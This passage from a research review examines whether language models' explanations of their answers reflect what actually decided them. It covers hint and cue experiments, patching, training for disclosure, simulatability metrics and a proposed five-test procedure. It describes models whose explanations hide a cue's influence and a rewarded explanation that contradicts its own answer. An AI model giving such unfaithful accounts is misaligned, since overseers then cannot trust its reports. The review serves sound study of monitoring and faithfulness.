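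However, the control may be too strict. The scrambled directions come from the same pairs of prompts, which differ only in the option the expert named. They probably still lie among the directions in which the expert's choice changes the model's state, so erasing one could remove some real information about that choice. Scrambling also changed how the training examples linked the options to one another, so Eftekharizadeh calls the control a stress test rather than a way of isolating the cue.

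The third test found even less of an effect in the two Qwen models. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, while the effect in Qwen3-8B was statistically significant but only about 0.01% as large as the natural change.

### One partial pass

Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which followed the expert less often. The cue raised its rate of choosing the named option by 29.7 points, but its explanations credited the expert in 1.4% of cases. In this model, the test passed for one type of edit, which replaced the state's value along the direction with the value it takes when the expert names the other option. The effect was 0.047% of the natural change, and it exceeded both kinds of control each time Eftekharizadeh redrew them. Erasing the direction had no clear effect.

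But the edit to the real direction was about three times as large as the edits to the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those to the random ones. The scrambled directions produced 16% to 23% of the real effect with edits 36% to 39% as large. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, equal edits would have produced roughly 40% to 65% of the real effect, and the test could have passed or failed. Eftekharizadeh reports a pass under the original rule, but doesn't treat it as clean evidence that the explanation uses the expert's choice. As we saw, changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer.

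Eftekharizadeh calls the influence "not established" rather than absent. The direction tests edited the activations along a single direction, at one token, in a very early layer. The influence could take a more complicated form or pass through other tokens or layers. The expert's sentence was also still in the prompt, and the model could read it directly while explaining, so an edit elsewhere might have little effect even if the explanation depended heavily on the expert. If the model did reread the sentence, that would show that its explanation used the cue, but not that it drew on how the cue had affected the answer.

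### Explanations that follow the model's behaviour

These four models had no special training in explaining themselves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave models such training and got more encouraging results. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered exam questions that included a line such as "Hint: A". The researchers recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Before this training, the model got this right less than a fifth of the time, even when given examples.

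Training a model to explain its answers can also change the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore used an objective with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{errors in the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{drift of the answers from the original model's}.$$

The answers still drifted somewhat, and the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5%. If it had only learned to imitate the training explanations, which described the original model, its explanations should have fitted the original's behaviour best. Where the two behaviours called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. The same pattern appeared when models judged people's conduct in Reddit posts and when they explained refusals. It reversed when Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero and let the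 answers drift freely.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to describe itself from explanations of an earlier version when those explanations remain mostly true of the model as it changes, because predicting its own behaviour is then a good way to produce the right explanation. To test this, they kept rewriting the explanations during training so that a chosen share was true of the current model. The model learned to describe itself when at least 70% were true, but not at 60% or below. Another experiment doesn't fit this suggestion, because with faster training the model's advantage in describing itself grew even though it drifted further from the explanations.

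The most persuasive evidence comes from invented questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal". Guo and colleagues trained the model on answers to these questions but not on explanations. The model then correctly described how the hint affected its answers 90.5% of the time, while a model that hadn't learned those answers did so only at chance. Unlike with the carried 1 in addition, common sense couldn't supply the right explanation, so the explanations had to draw on something that also determined the answers.

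### The reason, or something earlier?

The explanation may draw on something other than a record of how the model reached its answer. A model can work out what it would answer without a hint by going through the question again as though the hint weren't there. It can then report the hint's influence correctly even if it kept no trace of the earlier decision.

Guo and colleagues used patching to look for a closer connection. They paired questions that had the same hint but differed in the model's answer and in whether removing the hint would change it. They then copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation towards "would change" or "would not change". The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without control of drift and 0.20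 in the original model.

The patches were all in the text of the question, which comes at the start of both the answering prompt and the explaining prompt. The two runs therefore have identical activations up to the end of the shared text. A patch there changes the model's reading of the question before answering and explaining have separated:

$$A \leftarrow \text{processed question} \rightarrow E.$$

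This is common upstream processing. It could include the factor that decided the answer, in which case the explanation may be faithful, but the correlation doesn't show what the shared activity represents. Some tokens and layers may affect anything the model writes about the question. Eftekharizadeh's matched components were meant to detect this problem, and Guo and colleagues had no equivalent control. They could have asked the trained model something unrelated about the same text and checked whether the patches also changed that reply.

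The comparison with the other two models shows that a shared prompt doesn't guarantee a correlation of 0.89. The original model is a weak comparison because it could barely do the task. The model trained without drift control is a better comparison, and its lower correlation suggests that successful training brought the explanation closer to the processing that produced the answer.

A second patching test gave less clear results. The explanation names the answer that the model would give without the hint, so Guo and colleagues also measured how patching shifted that answer. These shifts were related to shifts in the explanation when the researchers patched from a "would change" question into a "would not change" one, but not in the other direction. They don't know why the two directions differed. This test was noisier because the patched tokens weren't part of a shared text.

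The criterion for drawing on a deciding factor requires changing the reason while holding the answer fixed, and neither patching test did this. The main test used pairs with different answers, so the explanation might have depended on the answer, or on whatever produced it, without drawing on the reason.

### Rewarding explanations for disclosure

The explanations in that study had a fixed form. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* applies training to explanations in the model's own words. The researchers add either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", to a question. The model answers, then writes 16 explanations of its answer. Each one earns a reward if it follows the if-and-only-if rule for mentioning the addition. The scores below are correlations between influence and mention, before and after training on the same kind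 of addition:

| Addition | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Familiar datasets | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Random word | New datasets | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Familiar datasets | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Opinion | New datasets | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The researchers say that the skill carries over well to new datasets, but hardly does for random words. They also report some transfer between kinds of addition. They write that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words. In their results table, however, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words, and the score for training on random words and testing on opinions is only 0.057.

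Models may score highly on opinions by mentioning the teacher whenever their answer agrees with the teacher's. This would work because the opinion always favours a wrong answer, so a model that gives the same answer was probably influenced by it. Both answers are in the text, so the model can follow this rule without access to what decided its answer. The rule would fail on questions where the model would have given the teacher's answer anyway, so those questions would be a better test.

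An explanation that makes little sense can also earn the reward if it mentions the inserted word. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting the word "tutorially" leads a model to answer that Remy will want to make sure the directions are accurate. The trained model's explanation includes "tutorially", so it gets full marks, even though its claim that Remy won't worry about accuracy contradicts the answer.

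Before training began, the researchers determined which additions changed the model's answer, and they didn't update those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that this could affect the results. They say in one place that the final evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, and in another that it uses the original model's. If it used the original model's, the scores partly measure how well the explanations describe the model as it was before training. Guo and colleagues' distinction between current and original behaviour would have been useful here.

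### Selecting cases with the same answer

Cases in which the model gave the same answer for different reasons may also differ in difficulty. If researchers just collect such cases and compare them, the explanations can seem to depend on the reasons when they don't.

Suppose half the questions are hard, and an expert recommends B on a random half of all the questions. With the expert, the model answers B on 60% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Without the expert, it does so on 5% and 45%. Its explanations are hesitant on 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones, and they never draw on the expert at all. If we select the B answers, or instead write B as the answer to every question, we get:

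| | Share of hard questions | Hesitant explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose B, expert present | 57% | 54% |
| Model chose B, no expert | 90% | 74% |
| Experimenter wrote B, expert present | 50% | 50% |
| Experimenter wrote B, no expert | 50% | 50% |

Among the answers that the model chose, explanations are 20 points less hesitant when the expert is present. It looks as though the explanation reflects the expert's influence, but the difference comes entirely from the selection. In the graph

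$$\text{expert} \rightarrow A \leftarrow \text{difficulty} \rightarrow E,$$

the expert and the difficulty are unrelated until we select on $A$, much as ability and wealth may be unrelated until the university selects its students.

Collecting more cases wouldn't help. Matching the groups on difficulty would help only if researchers could measure difficulty well and nothing else affected both the answer and the explanation. Eftekharizadeh avoids the problem by writing the same answer into every prompt and including questions on which the model had resisted the expert. But one passage of the paper describes the internal tests as covering only questions where the cue had changed the answer and the explanation hadn't mentioned the cue. That restriction would bring back some of this selection.

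### What forcing the answer costs

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that magicians use "forcing" to mean steering a spectator to an option that she believes she chose freely. An experimenter who writes the model's answer goes further, because the model makes no choice. The question "Why did you choose B?" then has a false premise, and "because the expert did" would be a false reply. The experiment can show whether the explanation changes with the expert's choice, but the explanation can't describe a real decision because the model didn't make one.

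This matters most for Eftekharizadeh's single pass. Llama-3.2-1B had resisted the expert on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions, so roughly half the explanations in its tests probably defended answers it wouldn't have given. It may process those explanations differently, much as Claude Opus 4.1 said it hadn't meant to write "bread" when nothing in its earlier activity fitted the word.

Telling a model that an answer is its own can also affect whether it keeps that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer that it could see. This tendency nearly disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. A model may stick with an answer it was forced to give as firmly as with one it chose.

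Researchers could avoid both problems by testing each question under several conditions, with the model set to always choose its most probable answer. They would keep only the questions that the model answers with D when the prompt adds nothing, B when an expert recommends B, and B when the prompt instead contains a misleading fact about Mercury. Both groups would then contain the same questions, so they wouldn't differ in difficulty, and the model would have chosen every answer itself. The results would apply only to questions on which each addition alone can change the model's answer.

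## Does the explanation tell an observer anything that the answer does not?

If a model's explanation draws on its decision, the explanation may contain information that an observer who saw only the question and the answer could not have supplied. Psychologists looked for such information in people's explanations long before researchers did so in language models.

### Explanations an outsider could have given

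In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. A stocking's knit seems a more plausible cause than its position on a table.

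If that is right, someone who never made the choice should give the same explanation. Nisbett tested this with a colleague, Bellows. Participants read a long job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed how such details would influence them. The correlations were:

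| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants reported accurately what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups applied the same theory about what influences people. They propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

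The main criticism is that similar reports can have different sources. A participant who correctly remembers that good grades impressed her will agree with an observer who guesses that they would. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the test is confounded if this similarity is treated as evidence against access. In their 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them. They recommend asking under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it at all.

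The ratings on which participants were inaccurate are better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson, but each correlation compares averages for only five details. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide what individual participants knew about their own ratings.

If a person's or model's explanation matches what outsiders say, it could have been produced without access to the decision, though the person or model may still have had that access. Positive evidence of access requires explanations that do better than an outsider's.

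### Giving the answer away

Researchers measure what an explanation adds by its simulatability, which is how well it helps an observer predict what the model does. In the simplest test, the observer predicts the model's answer from the question alone, then again from the question and the explanation. The rise in accuracy is the simulatability gain. But an explanation that ends "so the answer is B" gives the answer away, a problem called leakage.

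Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The observer also guesses the answer from the explanation alone, and the explanation counts as leaking if that guess is right. The researchers then calculate the gain $G$ separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}}{2}.$$

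Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The ordinary gain is $0.9 \times 40 - 0.1 \times 10 = 35$ points, but the adjusted gain is $(40 - 10)/2 = 15$ points.

The correction is partial because leaking explanations still determine half the score. It also doesn't distinguish an explanation that states the answer from one that gives a reason that makes the answer obvious, though the second may be what the observer needs.

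The researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoid the problem differently. Their observer already knows the model's answer and has to predict its answer to a related question, called a counterfactual. Restating the original answer then gives the observer no new information. They measure the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

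$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they do harm. For Qwen3-32B, observers were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them:

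$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8144 - 0.7118}{1 - 0.7118} = \frac{0.1026}{0.2882} \approx 0.356.$$

Observers who had Claude Opus 4.5's explanations did equally well, and were right 81.38% of the time, but the model's NSG was only 28.4%. They were already right 74.00% of the time without the explanations, so there was less to gain. A model can have a lower NSG because its behaviour is easier to predict from its answers, not because its explanations are less faithful.

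Chance also limits the score, because no observer can perfectly predict a model that sometimes answers the same question differently. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, not 100%.

### What 7,000 pairs of questions showed

The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets ask for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about whether a car should swerve. In the six prediction datasets, the counterfactual was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids the odd questions that inserting random words can produce. Five language models served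 as observers.

On average across tasks, explanations helped observers predict all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, or from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It varied widely between tasks and was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of the dilemmas scored −30.4%, which means they made observers worse at predicting its choices.

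For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanation in the reply with the reasoning trace. The explanations in the replies were consistently more useful to observers. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

Some of the gain has little to do with the reasons the explanations give. Without explanations, observers too often expected the model to change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without explanations and 20.4% with them, an improvement of 18.4 points. Its improvement over all pairs was only 11.9 points, so the explanations must have helped less, or even done harm, when the answer did change. The same is true of the other four observers. An explanation that merely makes the first answer sound well founded could lead observers to expect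 it again.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, with most of the larger models between 6% and 9%. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

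That explanation clearly misstates what decided the answer, but the overall rate is harder to interpret. The definition includes cases that the observers would have got wrong even without the explanation, and cases in which the model happened to give an unusual answer. In the income-prediction task, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers interpret this more as a sign that models have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts than as a sign that they hide a social bias.

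### Swapping the explanation

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The observer still saw the same question, answer and counterfactual. These are the NSGs for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
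|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The models' own explanations improved observers' predictions more than the substitutes did in every family, but the substitutes produced 88% to 95% as much improvement. If observers are right about 72% of the time without an explanation, the difference is only 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred. An outsider could therefore have told the observers most of what they learned, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

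One case shows how an explanation can add information to the answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had more education and had worked there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted a model's counterfactual answer correctly when they had that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's. Because both models gave the same original answer, the observers couldn't have learned from it which reasons mattered to which model.

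The comparison may be uneven. According to the paper's text, the observers came from outside both models' families, but its formula for the swapped explanations excludes only the family of the model that wrote them. If the researchers used the formula, the weakest observer, Qwen3-32B, judged the swapped explanations for Qwen 3 but not the original ones, which would exaggerate the advantage of Qwen 3's own explanations. For Gemini 3, however, the formula would exclude the strongest observer from judging the original explanations, and these still did better than the swapped ones.

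Being able to read its own reasoning trace may help a model explain itself better than an outsider can, but it can't be the whole reason. The Gemma 3 models have the advantage without writing a trace, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 kept advantages of 3.4 and 8.9 points when the researchers switched their reasoning off. However, the researchers randomized whether a model wrote its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation written first could have helped to cause the answer.

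The swap also leaves one shared cause in place. Suppose Claude generally believes that low pay makes people leave. That belief could shape its explanation, its original answer and its answer to the counterfactual, even if the explanation doesn't draw on the original decision. Claude would then be applying a theory, as Nisbett and Wilson think people do, but because the theory is its own, it would fit Claude's behaviour better than GPT-5.2's theory does. The swap therefore shows that an explanation can contain information about a model that the model's answer doesn't, but not that the explanation meets Lindsey's grounding requirement, under which it must depend on the particular state it describes.

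### Looking for privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can report on itself more reliably than an equally informed outsider can. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the outsider's method must use no more computation than the model's own. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she then says she has a fever, her report is correct and her temperature caused it, but anyone could have read the thermometer.

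Song and colleagues applied this standard to Comșa and Shanahan's task, in which a model estimates its own temperature setting. Four models wrote sentences at various settings. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always judged the setting high, and when told to write a factual one, they judged it low, whatever the actual setting was. They were no better at judging their own setting than another model's.

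Accuracy was no better than chance for either kind of judgment. This is a good reason to doubt the earlier result, but it is weak evidence about explanations of answers, because the software applies the sampling temperature only after the network has computed its probabilities. The network may therefore have had no information about the temperature, whereas the factors that decide an answer do affect the network.

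Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with a task that does concern the network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had chosen a direction in that activity and sorted sentences about everyday conduct by how strongly the activity pointed along it. The model then had to learn the categories from examples, which Llama 3.1 8B did well above chance. But when the direction came from the main pattern of variation in the activity, a probe that saw only the input words did at least as well as Llama with the same number of examples.

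In another version, the direction came from a classifier trained to recognise unethical conduct. Singh and colleagues shuffled the classifier's training labels, so the resulting direction still measured something about the model's activity but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common category. This shows that the model's earlier success didn't require access to its own activity. It doesn't prove that the model has no such access, because an arbitrary direction may just be hard to learn from a few examples.

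Two studies that trained models to predict themselves reached opposite conclusions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of hint task as Guo and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether and how removing the hint would change its own answer, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the same thing about Qwen. Qwen's predictions were completely right 83.4% of the time, and Llama's 58.1%.

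In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of behaviour. They searched conversations, most of them real, for unexpected replies, then had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated what the function `randomNum(max, min)` returns in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the model made that mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model.

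The model trained on itself did no better than the outsider in either direction. All four trained predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and only read the conversation.

### Why the results conflict

Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues used essentially the same two models, so the conflict probably comes from the tasks:

| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
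|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Letter chosen in an exam question | Anything unexpected in a reply |
| Edit | Removing a hint | Many kinds of change to the prompt |
| Prediction | Whether the answer changes, and to what | Yes or no |
| Advantage over the outsider | Large | None |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the difference and offer two possibilities. The first is that the effect is fragile. They note that Felix Binder and colleagues found no such advantage with hints in another pair of models. Singh and colleagues report, however, that Binder's team did find that models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do. The second possibility is that a varied task takes more training. Both predictors must first learn how the target model generally behaves, and any use of privileged information may come only later. There is less to learn first when the task has only one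 kind of hint.

The tasks may also differ in how easily a model can reproduce its own behaviour before predicting it. Qwen can predict the answer it would give without a hint by working through the exam question again and seeing which letter it favours. Llama needs information about which questions Qwen tends to get wrong and which wrong options it tends to choose. But many of the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied appear somewhere in a long reply, and the model has to answer yes or no immediately. It can't first write out its reply to the edited prompt, so it may have little advantage over a different model.

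In their other experiments, Li and colleagues gave the predictor some of the target model's internal activity. This gives a further advantage to models whose own activity has a similar format, since they can probably interpret it more easily. When the task was to describe what a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activity represents, that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 if the researchers first trained a converter between the two formats. These results suggest that similarity to the target helps a predictor, which is different from a model having access to itself.

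Training also matters. Before training, Qwen3-8B was completely right about a hint's effect only 8.9% of the time, and it predicted a change in just 8.6% of cases. The models that Song and colleagues and Singh and colleagues tested weren't trained for their tasks, so they might have failed to report information that they could have learned to use. But success after training doesn't show that a model already had the ability, because the training may have created it.

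Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations. These improved weaker observers' predictions but misled stronger observers, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A bad explanation can reduce accuracy more when the observer already predicts the model well.

### Good predictions from the wrong process

Even a clear advantage over outsiders wouldn't show that a model can report how it reached an answer. A model that correctly reports a hint's influence may just be rehearsing the question without the hint, and the patching experiments of Guo and colleagues didn't rule this out. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a model uses its internal states to judge whether a text is positive or negative, but nobody would say that it is introspecting on them.

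To an observer who only wants to predict what the model will do, it may not matter whether the model rehearses or remembers. It matters more that an explanation can predict the model's answers well and still be wrong about how the model reached them, as with the carried 1. This is a particular risk when the counterfactuals come from real records, because features in such records often change together.

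Suppose a model predicts whether employees will leave from how long they have worked there, but says that it went by their age. In 80 of 100 pairs, either both features change enough to matter or neither does. In the other 20, only one does. An observer who believes the explanation will be right about the first 80 pairs and wrong about the other 20. If the observer would have been right 60% of the time without it, the NSG is

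$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.5.$$

That is higher than the average for any of the 18 models, even though the explanation is false every time. Only the 20 pairs in which age and length of service point to different answers could show that it is false.

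## What experiment would separate a faithful explanation from agreement by shared cause?

Every test gives the same result for at least two of the causal arrangements, so no single test can separate them all. The procedure below combines five tests. All five have published precursors, but the combination, the table of predictions and the worked example are this reference's own proposal. Nobody seems to have run the whole procedure on one model.

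1. Edit the explanation. Keep the prompt the same, replace or resample the chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes.
2. Force another answer. Write an answer that the model didn't give into its reply, and see whether the explanation defends it.
3. Change the deciding factor with the answer fixed. Take questions on which an expert's choice and a misleading fact each lead the model to B, and see whether the stated reason changes with the real one.
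4. Compare cues that mattered with cues that did not. Among answers that match a cue, see whether explanations credit the cue more often when it changed the answer.
5. Measure information beyond the answer. See whether the model's own explanation helps an observer predict its other answers more than another model's explanation of the same answer does.

Measuring the overlap between an answer and its explanation cannot replace these interventions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three overlap scores with a causal measure in five models on three sets of questions and found average rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.22.

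### What each arrangement predicts

| Arrangement | 1. Edit the explanation | 2. Force another answer | 3. Change the factor, answer fixed | 4. Cues that mattered against cues that did not | 5. Information beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation causes the answer | Answer changes | No change, as the text is already written | Text changes but may not name the factor | Ratio above 1 only if the text names the cue | Some |
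| The answer causes the explanation | No change | Explanation defends the new answer | No change | Ratio about 1 | None |
| A commitment causes both | No change | Explanation still supports the old answer | No change | Ratio about 1 | Little |
| A cue in the prompt causes both, by separate routes | No change | Explanation still cites the cue | Stated reason changes | Ratio about 1 | None |
| The deciding factor causes both, and the explanation names it | No change | Explanation still gives the old reason | Stated reason changes | Ratio well above 1 | Some |
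| Mixture | Smaller shift | Some explanations switch sides | Smaller change | Ratio closer to 1 | Less |

The predictions assume that each test works perfectly. The first test applies only to chains of thought.

The fourth row describes a model that repeats any advice it finds in the prompt. It passes the third test, and only the last two columns distinguish it from a model whose explanations draw on what decided the answer. The fourth test is also easy to do, since it needs only two runs per question and no access to the model's internals.

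### Working through the fourth test

Suppose the cue is a sentence saying which option an expert chose. Researchers run the model on many questions with the cue and keep those on which the answer matches it. They then run each of these questions again without the cue. If the answer changes, they conclude that the cue mattered. If it stays the same, the model would apparently have given that answer anyway. They stop when they have 100 questions of each kind, and count how many explanations from the runs with the cue credit the expert. Two models might give these results:

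| | Credits the cue when it mattered | Credits the cue when it did not | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 1.03 (0.82 to 1.30) |
| Model 2 | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 6.0 (3.3 to 11.0) |

Both models would score 60% if we checked only the cases in which the cue mattered. But when Model 1 credits the expert, the probability that the expert changed its answer rises only from 50% to 51%, while for Model 2 it rises from 50% to 86%.

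The intervals come from a standard approximation. If $a$ of $n$ explanations credit the cue in the first group and $b$ of $m$ do in the second, the logarithm of the ratio has the interval

$$\ln\frac{a/n}{b/m} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{m}}.$$

Model 1's interval includes 1, but it also includes 1.3, so its explanations may contain a little information about the cue's influence. Narrowing the interval to about 10% on either side would take roughly 590 questions in each group.

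The ratio doesn't depend on how often cues decide answers, but the probability that a credited cue decided the answer does. If a cue decides only 10% of the answers that match it, Model 2's crediting it raises that probability from 10% to 40%, not to 86%. The same caution applies to the figures in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). With one kind of cue, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue in 59.4% of the answers that the cue had switched, and 63.0% of its mentions were in such answers. With another kind, the figures were 22.2% and 84.6%. The second cue's mentions could be more concentrated in switched answers just because that cue switched answers more often.

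Correlations have the same weakness. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, an expanded version of their word-insertion study, derive how the correlation between influence and mention depends on the share of edits that change the answer. Model 2's correlation is 0.52 in the balanced sample, but it would be only 0.19 if 1.4% of cues changed the answer, the rate they found for inserted words with one model on one dataset. To avoid this, they propose asking for explanations of different lengths, plotting the rate of mentions when a word changed the answer against the rate when it didn't, and measuring the area under the curve. With a single length, the area is (1 + the difference between the two rates) / 2, which gives 0.51 for Model 1 and 0.75 for Model 2.

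### Which option the cue should name

In most cue experiments, the cue names a wrong option. A model seldom picks that option without help, so the second group is hard to fill. Anyone can also infer the cue's influence from the answer alone, as with the teacher's opinions discussed earlier. For that reason, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cues the correct answer, which the model will often give anyway.

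But this brings back the problem of difficulty. The cue now matters only on questions the model gets wrong without it, and those are harder than the ones it gets right.

An experimenter could show a second model the same questions, cues and answers, but not how the first model chose those answers, and ask it to explain each answer as if it were its own. If its explanations credit the expert in 45 and 15 cases, a ratio of 3, then question difficulty might account for much of the first model's ratio of 6. If the second model's ratio is close to 1, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

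### When the answer varies from run to run

A single run without the cue doesn't establish what the model would have answered in the cued run if the cue had been removed, because the software draws tokens at random. Suppose that on one question the model gives the cued answer in 80% of runs with the cue and 40% of runs without it. When a run with the cue gives the cued answer, a second run without the cue will give a different answer 60% of the time, and researchers will conclude that the cue mattered. The other 40% of the time, they will conclude that it didn't, even though the question and both prompts are the same. Their conclusion depends on chance in the second run, which can't have affected the explanation the model wrote in the first.

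Mistaken labels pull the ratio towards 1 if the mistakes are unrelated to what the explanations contain, so they can hide a difference but can't create one. For example, if 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, Model 2's rates of 60% and 10% will appear as 50% and 20%, and the ratio will fall from 6 to 2.5.

The simplest remedy is to have the model always choose its most probable token, so that each prompt has one answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* does this. But any added sentence may change the answer of a model that is nearly undecided, so researchers should also try adding a neutral sentence, such as "An expert has looked at this question."

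Alternatively, they can run each question many times and keep only the clear cases. For example, they might keep a question only if the model gives the cued answer in at least 19 of 20 runs with the cue, and in either at most 1 or at least 19 of 20 runs without it. Some questions will pass this filter by luck. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released OpenAI's code for cross-fit filtering, which makes comparisons of this type less sensitive to questions dominated by noise. Cross-fitting generally means choosing questions with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another.

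If researchers can't remove the randomness, they can calculate how much it leaves open. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, did this for monitors that read a chain of thought and look for signs of a cue's influence. The same arithmetic works for explanations that credit a cue. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of the cued answer with and without the cue, and let $T$ be the share of matching answers whose explanations credit it. At least a share $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the matching answers would not have occurred without the cue. The rate $r$ at which explanations credit the cue in those cases then satisfies

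$$\max\left(0, \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right).$$

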